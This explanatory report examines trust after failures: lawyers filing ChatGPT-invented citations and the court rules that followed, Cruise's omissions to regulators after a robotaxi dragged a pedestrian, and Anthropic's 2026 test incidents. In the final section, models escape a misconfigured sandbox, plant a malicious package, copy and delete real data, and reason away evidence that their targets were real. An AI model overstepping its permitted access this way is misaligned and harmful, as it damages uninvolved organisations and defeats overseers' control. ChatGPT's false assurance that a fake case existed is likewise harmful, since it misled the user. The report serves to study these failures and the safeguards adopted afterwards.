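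One of the invented cases, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, had a docket number, the names of three real judges and a citation in the usual format. ChatGPT's text starts as a claim over the death of George Varghese and turns into a complaint by Anish Varghese about an overbooked flight. Judge Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish".

Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the filing on 1 March 2023. LoDuca checked the style but read none of the cases. Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of them. Neither Schwartz nor LoDuca withdrew the filing. When the judge ordered copies in April, LoDuca got more time by falsely claiming to be on holiday, then filed excerpts that ChatGPT had written. Schwartz had searched for *Varghese* and failed to find it, but he didn't tell the court. He and LoDuca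 did not admit that the cases were bogus until 25 May.

Schwartz had also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real. It falsely replied that the case "does indeed exist" and was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two main legal databases. He gave conflicting accounts of when he asked. His first affidavit strongly suggested that the answer had misled him before he filed, but he later said that he had asked only after the judge threatened sanctions, when he already suspected the truth.

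Castel ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay a joint penalty of $5,000 and to write to Mata and to every judge ChatGPT had named as the author of an invented opinion. A judge who imposes such a penalty without a request from the other side must find bad faith, and Castel relied heavily on what the lawyers did after Avianca challenged the citations. Their conduct then turned a competence failure into an integrity failure, and Castel wrote that the record would have looked "quite different" if they had admitted the truth in March or April.

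Later courts also treated concealment as the more serious offence. Vaquill AI (2026), a legal data company, quotes two appeals courts that fined lawyers in 2026. One said that more candour would probably have led to lighter penalties, and the other said that it might have. In one of these cases, *Lnu v. Blanche*, the court also suspended the lawyers from practising before it for six months.

### Early orders about AI

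The lawyers in *Mata* broke a rule much older than chatbots when they cited invented opinions. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who signs a filing certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious case for changing it. Castel saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, and his order imposed no new duty on lawyers who use one.

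Other judges had not waited for his decision. The New York Times reported the case on 27 May 2023, and the first standing order on AI followed three days later. A standing order sets out what a judge requires in every case before them. Grossman, Grimm and Brown (2023), in *Is Disclosure and Certification of the Use of Generative AI Really Necessary?*, quote four of the earliest:

| Judge | Date in 2023 | What the order required |
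|---|---|---|
| Starr, Texas | 30 May | A certificate that generative AI would draft no part of any filing, or that a human would check its text against print reports or traditional databases |
| Baylson, Pennsylvania | 6 June | Disclosure of any use of AI, and a certificate that every citation was accurate |
| Fuentes, Illinois | 8 June | Disclosure of the generative AI tool and how the party had used it |
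| Vaden, Court of International Trade | 8 June | Disclosure of the program and the passages it had helped to draft, and a certificate that no confidential business information had leaked |

Disclosure helps a judge identify which filings to suspect, while a certificate requires someone to promise that they have checked. Only the certificates on citations repeat the older duty, since Vaden's dealt with a different danger. Judge Newman in Ohio went further and banned AI except for information from legal search engines, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2024). Judge Johnston in Illinois told AI users to obey Rule 11 and the other existing rules, according to eDiscovery Today (2023). *Navigating AI Disclosure Rules in New York Courts* (National Law Review, 2025) reports that hundreds of state and federal judges had issued orders or guidance on AI by November 2025.

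A lawyer with cases before several judges therefore had to find out which rules applied in each case. The orders could also be hard to interpret. Grossman and colleagues ask whether a lawyer who corrects a brief with Grammarly, a writing assistant, has to disclose it. Baylson's order covered AI used "in any way". The UNC Law Library's *Judicial Guidance on the Use of GenAI in Court* points out that Westlaw and Lexis have used AI to rank search results for decades. Read literally, the order would have required nearly every lawyer to disclose something even before ChatGPT existed.

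### Why the Fifth Circuit dropped its rule

In November 2023 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, proposed a rule for all its filings. Lawyers and people representing themselves would have to certify either that they had not used generative AI to draft a document or that a human had checked all the text it produced, including citations and legal analysis. An article in The Texas Lawbook called the proposal largely redundant and warned of "satellite litigation", in which the parties argue about the certificate instead of the case. Most comments from lawyers were negative, according to eDiscovery Today's *No Generative AI Certification Rule for 5th Circuit* (2024).

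The Fifth Circuit abandoned its proposed rule on AI in June 2024. Its *Court Decision on Proposed Rule* reminded lawyers to check their filings carefully and warned that "I used AI" would not excuse an offence. The notice cited Rule 6(b)(1)(B), on forms for certain bankruptcy appeals, instead of Rule 46(b)(1)(B), on disciplining lawyers. According to the National Law Review's *The Fifth Circuit Warned Lawyers to Verify Citations*, a large law firm repeated the mistake in its own analysis, and the error stayed on the court's website for more than two years. There is no evidence that AI was involved. Anyone who looked up the cited rule would have seen the error at once, but a rule that applies only to AI would not have caught it.

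Courts could punish lawyers under the older duty. In February 2026, for example, the Fifth Circuit used its existing powers to fine a lawyer $2,500 in *Fletcher v. Experian* for failing to verify AI-generated work and for a lack of candour about it.

Magistrate Judge Fuentes withdrew his AI order after almost a year because he found it no longer necessary and slightly burdensome, according to Law360's *Ill. Magistrate Judge Fuentes Talks Pulling Back AI Order*. Unlike Amazon's reset, the orders that Grossman and colleagues quote have no stated end date, so they stay in force until a judge changes or withdraws them.

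### Rules in late 2026

The American Bar Association, the national lawyers' organisation, left more to judgement. Its Formal Opinion 512 of 2024, which Vaquill AI quotes, requires managers of law firms to set clear policies on generative AI. The amount of checking it requires depends on the tool and the task, and it gives no figure. The firm that represented Mata bought a fuller research subscription and arranged compulsory AI training. In *Lnu*, the appeals court required the firm involved to file certifications for two years. Courts had already caught lawyers at both firms, so these measures may be stricter than what most firms demand before filing.

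Courts' requirements became more specific. From 1 January 2027, anyone who signs a filing in the Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court in Denver, will certify that a human has independently verified every citation. Henderson (2026), in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*, says the rule covers filings that use AI, which was true of the draft published in September. According to Baker Botts' *Every Cite, Every Time* (2026), the court widened the rule after public comment, so the final version applies whether or not a filing uses AI.

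Mondaq's *Ontario's New AI Rules* reports that Ontario made a similar choice. Connecticut's judges limited their verification rule to AI-generated material, according to Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*. New York's courts dropped the idea of disclosure but told lawyers to keep a record of their checks, according to The Professions Cloud's *New York Courts' AI Guide for Attorneys* (2026).

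| Court | Position in early December 2026 | What the signer must do | Limited to AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Circuit | No special rule | Check filings for truth and accuracy | No |
| Connecticut state courts | Requirement issued in 2026 | Verify citations, authorities and evidence that generative AI produced | Yes |
| Ontario civil courts | In force since 1 September 2026 | Certify that each authority in the written argument is genuine and supports the point | No |
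| New York state courts | Guide issued in October 2026 | Verify every citation and document the check | Part of a guide to AI |
| Texas Supreme Court | Provisionally approved, no final order | Vouch that citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated | No |
| Tenth Circuit | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Certify that authorities exist, quotations are accurate and each authority supports its point | No |

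A rule that applies to all filings is practical because the court doesn't have to establish whether anyone used AI. In a 2026 Ontario case, a written argument contained seven fake quotations attributed to real cases. The lawyer denied using AI and the court did not believe the denial, but under such a rule it would not have had to decide whether that was true.

### More cases, but not necessarily more errors

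The best-known count of these failures comes from Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist. According to Vaquill AI, his database listed 2,184 cases worldwide on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States. Charlotin explains in *AI Hallucination Cases* that it covers decisions that discuss the use of AI more than in passing and in which the court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material. He also includes some decisions where nobody confirmed the alleged use of AI. Most entries concern fake citations, but he also counts other invented arguments and evidence.

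People who represented themselves account for 885 of the American entries, or 59%, and lawyers for 587. Vaquill AI found that 116 of the lawyers' entries record a professional sanction, so the total number of entries is not a count of punished lawyers. The database does not identify the AI tool in 466 of the lawyers' entries, which shows how often courts would struggle to apply a rule that depended on which tool was used.

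The total also misses many cases. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026) notes that many invented citations escape notice, that judges do not always mention those they notice, and that most decisions come from state trial courts, whose rulings are hard to search. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) adds that the database relies partly on people sending in cases, so publicity can increase the count.

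American entries in the database involving lawyers rose from four in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. This count can rise even when the error rate falls, because it also depends on how many filings lawyers prepare with AI and how often judges notice inventions and write about them. Suppose that in one year lawyers file 10,000 documents written with AI, 2% contain an invented case, and judges write about 5% of those. The database would gain ten entries. If two years later lawyers file 200,000 such documents, 0.5% contain an invented case, and judges write about 20% of those, it would gain 200.

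Growth in users probably cannot explain the whole rise. If one lawyer in ten already used these tools in 2023, the number of users could have grown tenfold at most, while the entries grew about ninetyfold. The rest would have to come from lawyers using AI for more of their filings, from better detection or from a higher error rate. A survey of how many lawyers use AI could not separate these causes, because it would count someone who tried a chatbot once the same as someone who drafts every brief with it.

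Charlotin, as reported by Henderson, says that cases worldwide fell in 2026 and attributes the fall to greater awareness and better models. American entries involving lawyers had already passed the 2025 total by October, so the fall must have come during 2026 or among other litigants. Decisions also lag behind filings, so errors can decline for months before decisions do. In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a trademark dispute in New York, a lawyer filed a brief with invented cases in June 2025, and the judge imposed sanctions the following February.

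### What tests of newer tools found

Lawyers can now use AI research tools that search a legal database before they answer. *Hallucination-Free?*, a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues, tested leading products of this kind. The UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* gives their error rates as 17% to 33%. These rates cover any incorrect or misleading information, not only invented citations, and are too old to describe the tools of December 2026. Courts have still found errors from such tools since the study. In April 2026 the Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, warned that the risk remained even with trusted suppliers, in a case involving a lawyer who had used CoCounsel, an AI product sold with Westlaw.

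General chatbots are now much less likely to invent citations, the fault that misled Schwartz. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* describes an analysis, reported by Nature in November 2026, that used old test questions to compare 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. The newest models almost never cited nonexistent academic sources. Yet fabricated references in scientific papers have increased since 2023, probably because more people use language models, including older ones. Court citations may follow the same pattern, though the analysis did not test them.

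Even a small error rate per citation can matter in a long brief. If a tool invents one citation in 1,000, a brief with 30 citations has about a 3% chance (1 − 0.999³⁰) of containing at least one invented citation. If the tool invents one in 100, the chance is 26%.

The errors that remain may also be harder to find. A search exposes an invented case in seconds, but someone has to read a real case to discover that it does not support the argument. The filing in *Mata* cited invented cases, and Castel noted that nearly all the real decisions in it also failed to support the points the lawyers cited them for.

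### When checking cancels the time saved

The table below shows what it might cost to check a brief with 30 citations. It assumes that AI saves four hours of research and writing before anyone checks the result, and that a lawyer's hour costs $300. The minutes per citation are assumptions too.

| What the lawyer checks | Minutes per citation | Time for 30 citations | Cost | Net time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
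| The case exists | 1 | 30 minutes | $150 | 3.5 hours |
| The citation and quotations are also accurate | 4 | 2 hours | $600 | 2 hours |
| The case also supports the point | 10 | 5 hours | $1,500 | −1 hour |

If AI saves four hours on a brief with 30 citations, checking them cancels the saving when it takes eight minutes per citation, which is the time saved divided by the number of citations. If AI saved eight hours, the limit would be 16 minutes. Keeping a record, as New York asks, might add another minute per citation, or half an hour in all.

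The Texas proposal would mostly require the first two checks, while the Tenth Circuit's rule requires all three. AI doesn't really add the five hours in the last row, since a lawyer who finds cases by reading them has done most of this work before starting to write. AI can shorten the search and the drafting, but lawyers still have a duty, which predates AI, to read the cases they cite.

Fines alone give lawyers a weak reason to check their citations fully. The median fine is $3,000 among the 158 American entries for lawyers that list a sum of more than a dollar. Skipping a $1,500 full check would save money on average unless the chance of such a fine was above 50%. For the $150 check that each case exists, the threshold is only 5%. The larger risks are suspension, a ruined reputation and harm to the client. In *Flycatcher*, 14 of the 60 cases in one brief did not exist. Greenberg Traurig's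 *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026) recounts that the lawyer filed more invented citations after a warning. The judge entered judgment against the client and later made the lawyer pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs.

That lawyer had put the brief through three rounds of AI review without checking the citations himself. In a Louisiana case reported by The Straits Times, a clerk found fabricated quotes in a draft. The lawyer asked the chatbot Claude to correct them, then filed the result without reading it. Both men repeated Schwartz's mistake of using a chatbot to check text written by a chatbot.

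Some of the burden also falls on people who never chose to use AI. Avianca's lawyers and the judge had to search for cases that did not exist. When the European Court of Human Rights barred a Romanian lawyer for two years in November 2026, it complained of the time it had spent verifying her documents, according to UA.News' *The ECHR suspended a Romanian lawyer for two years*.

### Whether to keep the AI rules

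Disclosure made more sense in 2023 than it does now. When few lawyers used chatbots, a statement that one had helped to write a brief gave the judge a reason to look closely. If nine briefs in ten carried the same statement, it would hardly help the judge decide which ones to check. Grossman and colleagues argue that disclosure might also reveal something about a lawyer's strategy or discourage the use of tools that make legal help cheaper. But they see no problem in asking people without a lawyer to disclose help from AI. Such people often rely on free chatbots and may never have heard of Rule 11.

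The main argument for repealing AI-specific certificates is that they duplicate existing duties. *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, published by Clio, which sells software to law firms, argues that lawyers have always had to supervise whatever produces work in their name, and that rules about AI will probably become outdated. Another article in The Texas Lawbook warns that once AI is part of ordinary office software, it may become unreasonable to expect lawyers to verify everything it produces. This is a good objection to requiring lawyers to check all AI output, even punctuation corrections, but a much weaker one to requiring them to check 30 citations.

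Supporters of such rules reply that Rule 11's "reasonable inquiry" is vague, and that a list of checks is easier to follow. *The Tenth Circuit Should Adopt Its AI Verification Rule, With Clearer Standards*, in the National Law Review, makes this argument but admits that nobody has shown the instructions to work. Pfefferkorn notes in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* that the problem has persisted despite standing orders, ethics opinions and training. That is discouraging, but without a comparable group of courts that issued no orders, nobody can tell how many invented citations the orders prevented.

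On balance, a duty to verify every citation has held up better than a duty to disclose AI use. The part of the newer rules least likely to last may be the requirement that a human do the checking. Charlotin has developed an automated reference checker, and software that compares a brief with a database of real opinions could confirm that a case exists and that a quotation matches, without tiring as a lawyer might. Requiring a human reader is easier to defend when the question is whether the case supports the argument, because that takes judgement.

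Starr's order of May 2023 already let a party who believed a platform was accurate enough for legal work ask permission to rely on it and explain why. To show with 95% confidence that a tool invents no more than one citation in 1,000, a firm would need to check 3,000 citations, or 100 briefs of 30 citations each, and find none invented. A firm that keeps the records New York now asks for could collect that evidence during its ordinary work. It would have to start again whenever the supplier changed the model, and at a rate of one invention in 1,000, about 3% of its briefs could still contain an invented case.

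## Cruise after one robotaxi accident

Regulators who want to know what a driverless car did in a crash depend mostly on the company that holds the recordings. In October 2023 a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a San Francisco company majority-owned by General Motors (GM), dragged an injured woman along a street. Cruise's staff did not mention the dragging when they first briefed officials, and three weeks later California suspended the company's driverless permits. Cruise fixed the software within about a month of the accident, but it never ran a driverless service again, and GM stopped funding robotaxis in December 2024.

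### How the car misread the collision

The fullest account comes from two firms that Cruise hired, the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering consultancy Exponent. Cruise (2024) filed their findings with a California regulator and made them public. On the evening of 2 October, an empty Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a green light. A woman crossing against the signal passed in front of the Cruise car, then paused in the Nissan's lane. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph and threw her into the path of the Cruise car. The Nissan's driver fled.

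The pedestrian landed 0.78 seconds before the Cruise car hit her. Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided her only by braking the moment she landed. It began to brake 0.25 seconds before the impact and slowed from 19.1 to 18.6 mph. Earlier braking might have reduced her injuries, but people usually need more than a second to react, so a human driver would probably have hit her too.

After a collision, the software either kept the car where it was or pulled it over, depending partly on which side had been hit. Just before the impact, the car's laser sensors detected only the woman's raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane. The software therefore located her beside the car, recorded a side impact and set the car to pull over. The car was already in the outermost lane, where it could have stayed, but its map showed the edge of that lane in the wrong place. The car stopped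 for less than a tenth of a second, then drove about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph with the woman underneath.

The software never detected that the car was dragging someone. It stopped the car because one rear wheel was turning differently from the others, which it classified as a mechanical fault. Otherwise the car might have kept driving for up to 100 feet to find a place to pull over. Cruise staff in Arizona monitored the cars remotely, but Fortune (2024) reports that the investigation could not establish exactly what the staff saw. They could not instruct the car until it had come to its final stop.

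The first impact was largely bad luck, but the car then wrongly drove on as if it were safe and dragged the pedestrian. According to Exponent, an alert human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would have checked before driving on.

### What Cruise told regulators

By 3.45 the next morning, a Cruise engineer had worked out from the car's data that it had probably moved with the woman underneath. More than 100 employees knew this before the day's meetings with officials. In a preparatory meeting, a company lawyer called the movement the "biggest issue". The team still decided to play a 45-second video that showed the dragging, then wait for questions.

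| Officials | What happened on 3 October | When they had the full video |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco mayor's office | Video played twice, with connection problems | Not sent |
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator | Video froze and went blank | That afternoon |
| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues driverless permits | Cruise and the DMV disagree about what the video showed | 13 October |
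| City transport, police and fire officials | Video played repeatedly without trouble | Watched it in the meeting |
| California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses passenger services | Phone call; the two sides disagree about whether Cruise offered the video | 19 October |

The city officials noticed the car's second movement and asked about it, so the full video could show viewers what had happened. But Cruise's staff knew that NHTSA had not seen all of it. After the meeting with NHTSA, one of Cruise's lawyers wrote that the video had cut out before the car moved again. During the meeting, the engineer showing the video had said that the last thing anyone would want was to move the car with a pedestrian underneath. He was probably talking about the rescue, but nobody added that the car had already moved with the pedestrian underneath.

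NHTSA also requires written reports that describe what happened before, during and after a crash. Cruise left these largely to a paralegal, who did not know about the dragging when he filed the first one. The ten-day report omitted it too. The third report, filed on 3 November after GM had pressed for a fuller account, included the dragging.

Cruise showed journalists only a clip that ended before the dragging and told them that the car "came to a complete stop immediately". It continued to do so for hours after senior managers had learned otherwise. Early news reports had wrongly said that the Cruise car hit the woman first, and correcting them had become the executives' main concern.

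Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish any intention to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude. Its best argument is that Cruise sent the full video to NHTSA within hours, which would have been odd if the company wanted to hide the dragging. But the firm was working for Cruise and GM, and it interviewed 88 current or former Cruise workers and no regulators. Some of those workers described colleagues' relief that the DMV had missed the dragging.

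In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and by then it could no longer describe the whole affair as a failure of competence.

### A month to repair, fourteen to closure

| Date | Software | Company and regulators |
|---|---|---|
| 3 October 2023 | Engineers analyse the dragging | Cruise briefs officials and keeps its fleet running |
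| 16 October | Cruise is reviewing past driving and running simulations | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 24 October | Cruise has finished the review and is assessing the risk | The DMV suspends the driverless permits |
| 26 October | Cruise estimates how often the fault could recur | Cruise halts its driverless cars everywhere |
| 2 November | Cruise files a recall covering 950 vehicles, with a fix already on its supervised test cars | |
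| November and December | | The chief executive resigns, nine executives are dismissed and Cruise lays off 24% of its staff |
| January 2024 | | Cruise publishes the investigation and apologises |
| June to November 2024 | | Cruise agrees to penalties of $112,500 (CPUC), $1.5 million (NHTSA) and $500,000 (criminal case) |
| 10 December 2024 | | GM ends robotaxi funding |

The repair time was at most 31 days. There is no recovery time, because driverless service never returned.

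The day after the accident, engineers asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, and his chief operating officer decided the evidence did not justify it. Vogt reportedly called the accident an "edge case", meaning an extremely rare combination of events. The cars kept running with the fault for another three weeks.

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimates that the fault could contribute to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise's cars had driven just over five million miles when the accident happened. The chance of at least one such collision in five million miles was about 39% if the true rate was one per 10 million miles, and about 5% if it was one per 100 million. The accident therefore fits the higher rate better, though it doesn't rule out the lower one.

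Road testing alone would have taken a long time to show that the repair worked. To show with 95% confidence that such collisions happen less than once in 10 million miles, Cruise would have needed to drive 30 million miles without one, about six times as many as it had ever driven. Simulations could test the repair much sooner, and Cruise said the updated software would have kept the car still on 2 October. But regulators would have had to trust Cruise to choose the right simulations and report them fully, so the omissions weakened the evidence for the repair as well as the company's reputation.

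The DMV cited both the car's behaviour and Cruise's silence as reasons for the suspension. It would not consider lifting the order without an analysis of the cause, proof that the changes worked, and an explanation of why Cruise had not shared complete data at first. NHTSA was also examining another reported crash and two public reports of Cruise cars encroaching on people in crosswalks, so Cruise's fix for how its cars behaved after a collision could not resolve all of the agency's concerns.

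California's order left Cruise free to drive in other states. At its peak, the company also ran robotaxis in Austin, Houston and Phoenix (Wessling, 2024, *GM will no longer fund Cruise's robotaxi development*). Cruise stopped those services itself and did not restart them without human drivers, even with the fix ready. The halt was therefore long partly because executives wanted to regain public trust before they took the risk again.

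### Apology, denial and silence

Cruise first said little about the dragging, then defended its conduct, and finally apologised. One way to judge those choices is to compare them with experiments by Kim and colleagues, who asked 200 students to act as a manager hiring a senior tax accountant. Each student watched a recorded interview in which the recruiter said the candidate had reportedly filed a tax return understating a client's income. In some versions the alleged reason was that she did not know the tax rules well enough, and in others that she had done it on purpose. She then either apologised and promised it would not happen again, or denied it and blamed office politics.

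Apologising helped her more than denying the charge when she was accused of incompetence, but denial did more for her chances of being hired when she was accused of dishonesty. In a second experiment, 444 students also read an official ruling that she was guilty or innocent. If she was guilty, an apology worked better than a denial. But if she had acted dishonestly, lying about it as well did her almost no further harm on most measures. Neither response appeared to restore trust to its level before the accusation.

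Cruise's silence fits this design poorly. In *Silence Speaks Volumes*, Ferrin, Kim and colleagues (2007) tested a third response, in which the accused person neither confirms nor denies the charge. They found that it combined the disadvantages of apology and denial, since it leaves the question of guilt open and promises no improvement. Cruise did something similar on 5 October, when it did not answer a Forbes reporter who asked whether the car had dragged the woman, and prepared a statement for other journalists that it had nothing to add. In the meetings two days earlier, however, Cruise's silence was itself the violation. Nobody had yet accused the company of anything, so it did not have to choose between apology and denial.

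On 24 October Vogt wrote in a blog post that Cruise had "proactively shared information" with its regulators, including the full video. The CPUC called this misleading because the commission had waited more than two weeks for a full account. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that by January the company was "profoundly remorseful" about breaching the trust of regulators, the media and the public. It also published an investigation that attributed its conduct to bad judgement and found no proof that it intended to deceive. Cruise was therefore apologising for a failure of competence while contesting a failure of integrity, an approach roughly consistent with the experiments.

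That combination did not bring the driverless permits back before GM gave up, but this is weak evidence against the experiments. The students made one imaginary hiring decision about a stranger, whereas the DMV could demand documents, set conditions and wait. It had reason to care more about the documents and conditions than about the wording of an apology. Cruise, unlike the accountant, could also replace the people responsible. Eleven employees involved directly or indirectly in the briefings had left by late January.

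In an experiment, Fuoli et al. found that denial repaired trust in an organisation better than an apology, even when there was strong evidence of guilt, although they note that crisis specialists usually recommend apologising. Prosecutors can still charge a company for putting a false denial in an official report, even if the public forgives it.

### Whether money would have closed it anyway

When GM left the robotaxi business, it blamed the time and money needed to expand, and growing competition, according to WBHM's *GM to retreat from robotaxis and stop funding its Cruise autonomous vehicle unit*. It did not cite the accident. GM had put more than $10 billion into Cruise since 2016, as Traffic Technology Today's *GM pulls the plug on Cruise robotaxi project* reports, and Mary Barra, its chief executive, had once predicted annual revenue of $50 billion by 2030. The three penalties came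 to about $2.1 million, while GM expected the exit to save more than $1 billion a year, according to S&P Global's *General Motors plans to no longer fund Cruise's robo-taxi development*.

Ford and Volkswagen had made the same decision without such an accident when they stopped funding Argo AI, their joint self-driving company, in October 2022. GM invested another $850 million in Cruise in June 2024, after Cruise had lost its permits, laid off staff and apologised. That investment would be hard to explain if distrust alone had driven GM's later decision to stop funding Cruise's robotaxis.

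But the accident made the financial case much worse. Cruise kept spending while it earned nothing from driverless rides, and Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, gained more than a year of experience and customers. Transport Topics' *GM to Wind Down Robotaxi Operations Championed by CEO Barra* gives damage to GM's reputation and cost as reasons for the withdrawal, and notes that Waymo was expanding at the time. So some of the competition GM complained of had grown while its own cars were off the road.

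GM might well have left the robotaxi business within a few years anyway. The accident and the omissions probably brought the decision forward, but nobody outside the company can say by how much. The 14 months between the accident and the closure are therefore not a reliable measure of how long executives took to lose trust in the technology.

### Waymo and the rest of the industry

California's regulators let other robotaxis keep operating after Cruise's failure. NBC Bay Area reported in November 2023 that Waymo was still running driverless cars in California and elsewhere. In March 2024 the CPUC allowed Waymo to extend its paid service to Los Angeles and the peninsula south of San Francisco. Their response looks different from algorithmic transference, the tendency of people in experiments to expect one algorithm to repeat another's failure. Participants knew almost nothing about the second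 system, while the regulators had years of records from both companies. Cruise was also accused of withholding information, which reflects on the company more than on the technology.

Some rules became stricter for all operators. Starting in July 2026, a 2024 California law lets police notify any operator when its driverless car breaks a traffic rule. But the law mainly addresses complaints about everyday driving and blocked emergency vehicles, so it cannot be attributed to this accident alone.

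National surveys show no sharp drop in public trust after the accident. AAA, an American motoring organisation, asks drivers each year whether they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving car. The share who said yes rose from 55% in 2022 to 68% in early 2023, months before the accident, then fell to 66% in early 2024 and 61% in early 2025. Most of these drivers had never seen a robotaxi, so the reaction in San Francisco could have been stronger than the national figures suggest.

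Waymo has also had failures. It recalled the software in 672 cars in June 2024 after one hit a utility pole in Phoenix, and issued another recall in December 2025 after its cars illegally passed stopped school buses. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo said it contacted NHTSA the same day, and NHTSA opened an investigation. None of these failures led to a suspension like Cruise's. Prompt disclosure may have helped, but nobody in these incidents was hurt as badly as the woman in San Francisco, which could also explain the difference.

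GM moved its remaining self-driving work into cars it sells to the public. RoboticsTomorrow's *GM to refocus autonomous driving development on personal vehicles* describes the plan to merge Cruise's engineers with GM's own and build on Super Cruise, which steers the car while the driver watches the road. Super Cruise was available on more than 20 models. Owners drove over 10 million miles a month with it, about twice as far as Cruise's cars had driven before the accident. Those miles are weaker evidence of how the software would drive alone, because a driver can correct it.

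In October 2025 GM announced that it would let drivers take their eyes off the road, starting in 2028 with an electric Cadillac. GM still trusted automated driving enough to plan for more autonomy, but in a product that customers pay for and on roads where pedestrians are rare.

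## Anthropic after its models entered outside systems

Regulators doubted what Cruise told them about its robotaxi, but nobody suspected the software of driving more carefully when it recognised a simulation. Developers of the newest language models have to consider whether a model behaves better when it recognises a test. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, had to consider this in 2026, after several of its models broke into real organisations' computers during safety tests.

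The tests measured how well a model could carry out a cyberattack. In each one, Claude had to find a piece of secret information on another machine in a fictional scenario. Claude was told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake in an environment built by an outside company, Irregular, had left the connection open. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards that stop released versions from helping with attacks.

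On 30 July, Anthropic announced that it had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, each affecting a different organisation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published in September, added a fourth, which the first search had missed.

| Model | What happened |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Put a malicious package in a public software library, and 15 systems installed it |
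| Claude Opus 4.7 | Mistook a real company for the fictional target with a similar name, copied user data and deleted records |
| An internal research model | Entered an outside system, then stopped when it recognised that the system was real |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Tried to abandon a task that had become impossible, could not, and entered an outside system |

Anthropic had begun its search after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a closed test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that Meta had seen similar escapes. It adds that the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, had recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models, most of them by Mythos 5. Google's Gemini also entered real companies' systems during tests, as The Indian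 Express reported in September.

### From a configuration error to a fault in the models

In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures. The company said Claude had attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. The evidence was the reasoning the models write out as they work, in which Mythos 5 repeatedly called its surroundings simulated.

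By September Anthropic thought it had relied too heavily on Claude's stated beliefs. Researchers had replayed the Mythos 5 episode with clearer signs that the systems were real, and the model's behaviour barely changed. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now also blamed the models' biased reasoning, meaning that they interpreted evidence in whatever way justified carrying on, and their recklessness in pursuing a task. It called both faults *misalignment*, behaviour that departs from what a developer intends. But it found no attempt to hide anything and no goal beyond the assigned exercise.

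The two explanations call for different repairs. An engineer can close an internet connection in minutes, and an outsider can check that it is closed. It is much harder to remove a tendency to explain away evidence, and even harder to show that it is gone.

Before it had the evidence, Anthropic had given politicians the easier, more reassuring explanation. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, on the blog thezvi, quotes the critic Nathan Calvin, who complained that the company had told Congress in a letter that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and later backed away from the letter. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, accepted that Anthropic could have handled this better. Unlike Cruise, the company had announced the incidents itself, and it later published the full record of the worst one.

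Anthropic found no single cause in the models' training, but it regrets its choice of which version of Mythos 5 to release. It had trained two versions, one of them with exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. It released the other because employees found it more usable and its slightly worse results on alignment tests were within the normal variation.

In a later experiment, researchers gave a half-trained Mythos 5 a wider range of such exercises. Its average score for biased reasoning was 2.8 on a scale from 1 (best) to 10, compared with 4.1 for the released model. This is better evidence for a repair than a comparison between successive models, which differ in many other ways.

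### What changed, and who did the work

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes most of the changes made by the end of August. The September assessment adds the plans for disclosure.

| Area | Before | Afterwards | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Relied largely on the test environment being set up correctly | A closed environment by default, checked before every test, with explicit limits in the instructions | Outside testers, and Anthropic for its own tests |
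| Monitoring | Mostly automated reviews of a sample of transcripts after the event | Software blocks attempts to leave a test, ends the task and alerts a person | Software, and the staff who answer the alerts |
| Training | Staff sometimes dismissed warnings about flawed exercises | Riskier exercises paused for several weeks, some until a person has reviewed them | Reviewers and the teams that own the exercises |
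| Disclosure | Mainly reports published with each model | A regular process for publishing findings about model behaviour, and an outside investigation | Anthropic's researchers and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models |

Outside testers took on much of the new work. They must let the model search the test environment for weaknesses under close supervision, confirm that each exercise has a solution, and monitor every run. Anthropic had also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, but that effort began in April, so it was not a response to the July disclosure.

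By 31 August, Anthropic had restarted its own cybersecurity tests and those of its partners, and most of the paused training had resumed. Permission to run these tests therefore took about a month to return, and it came with more oversight than before.

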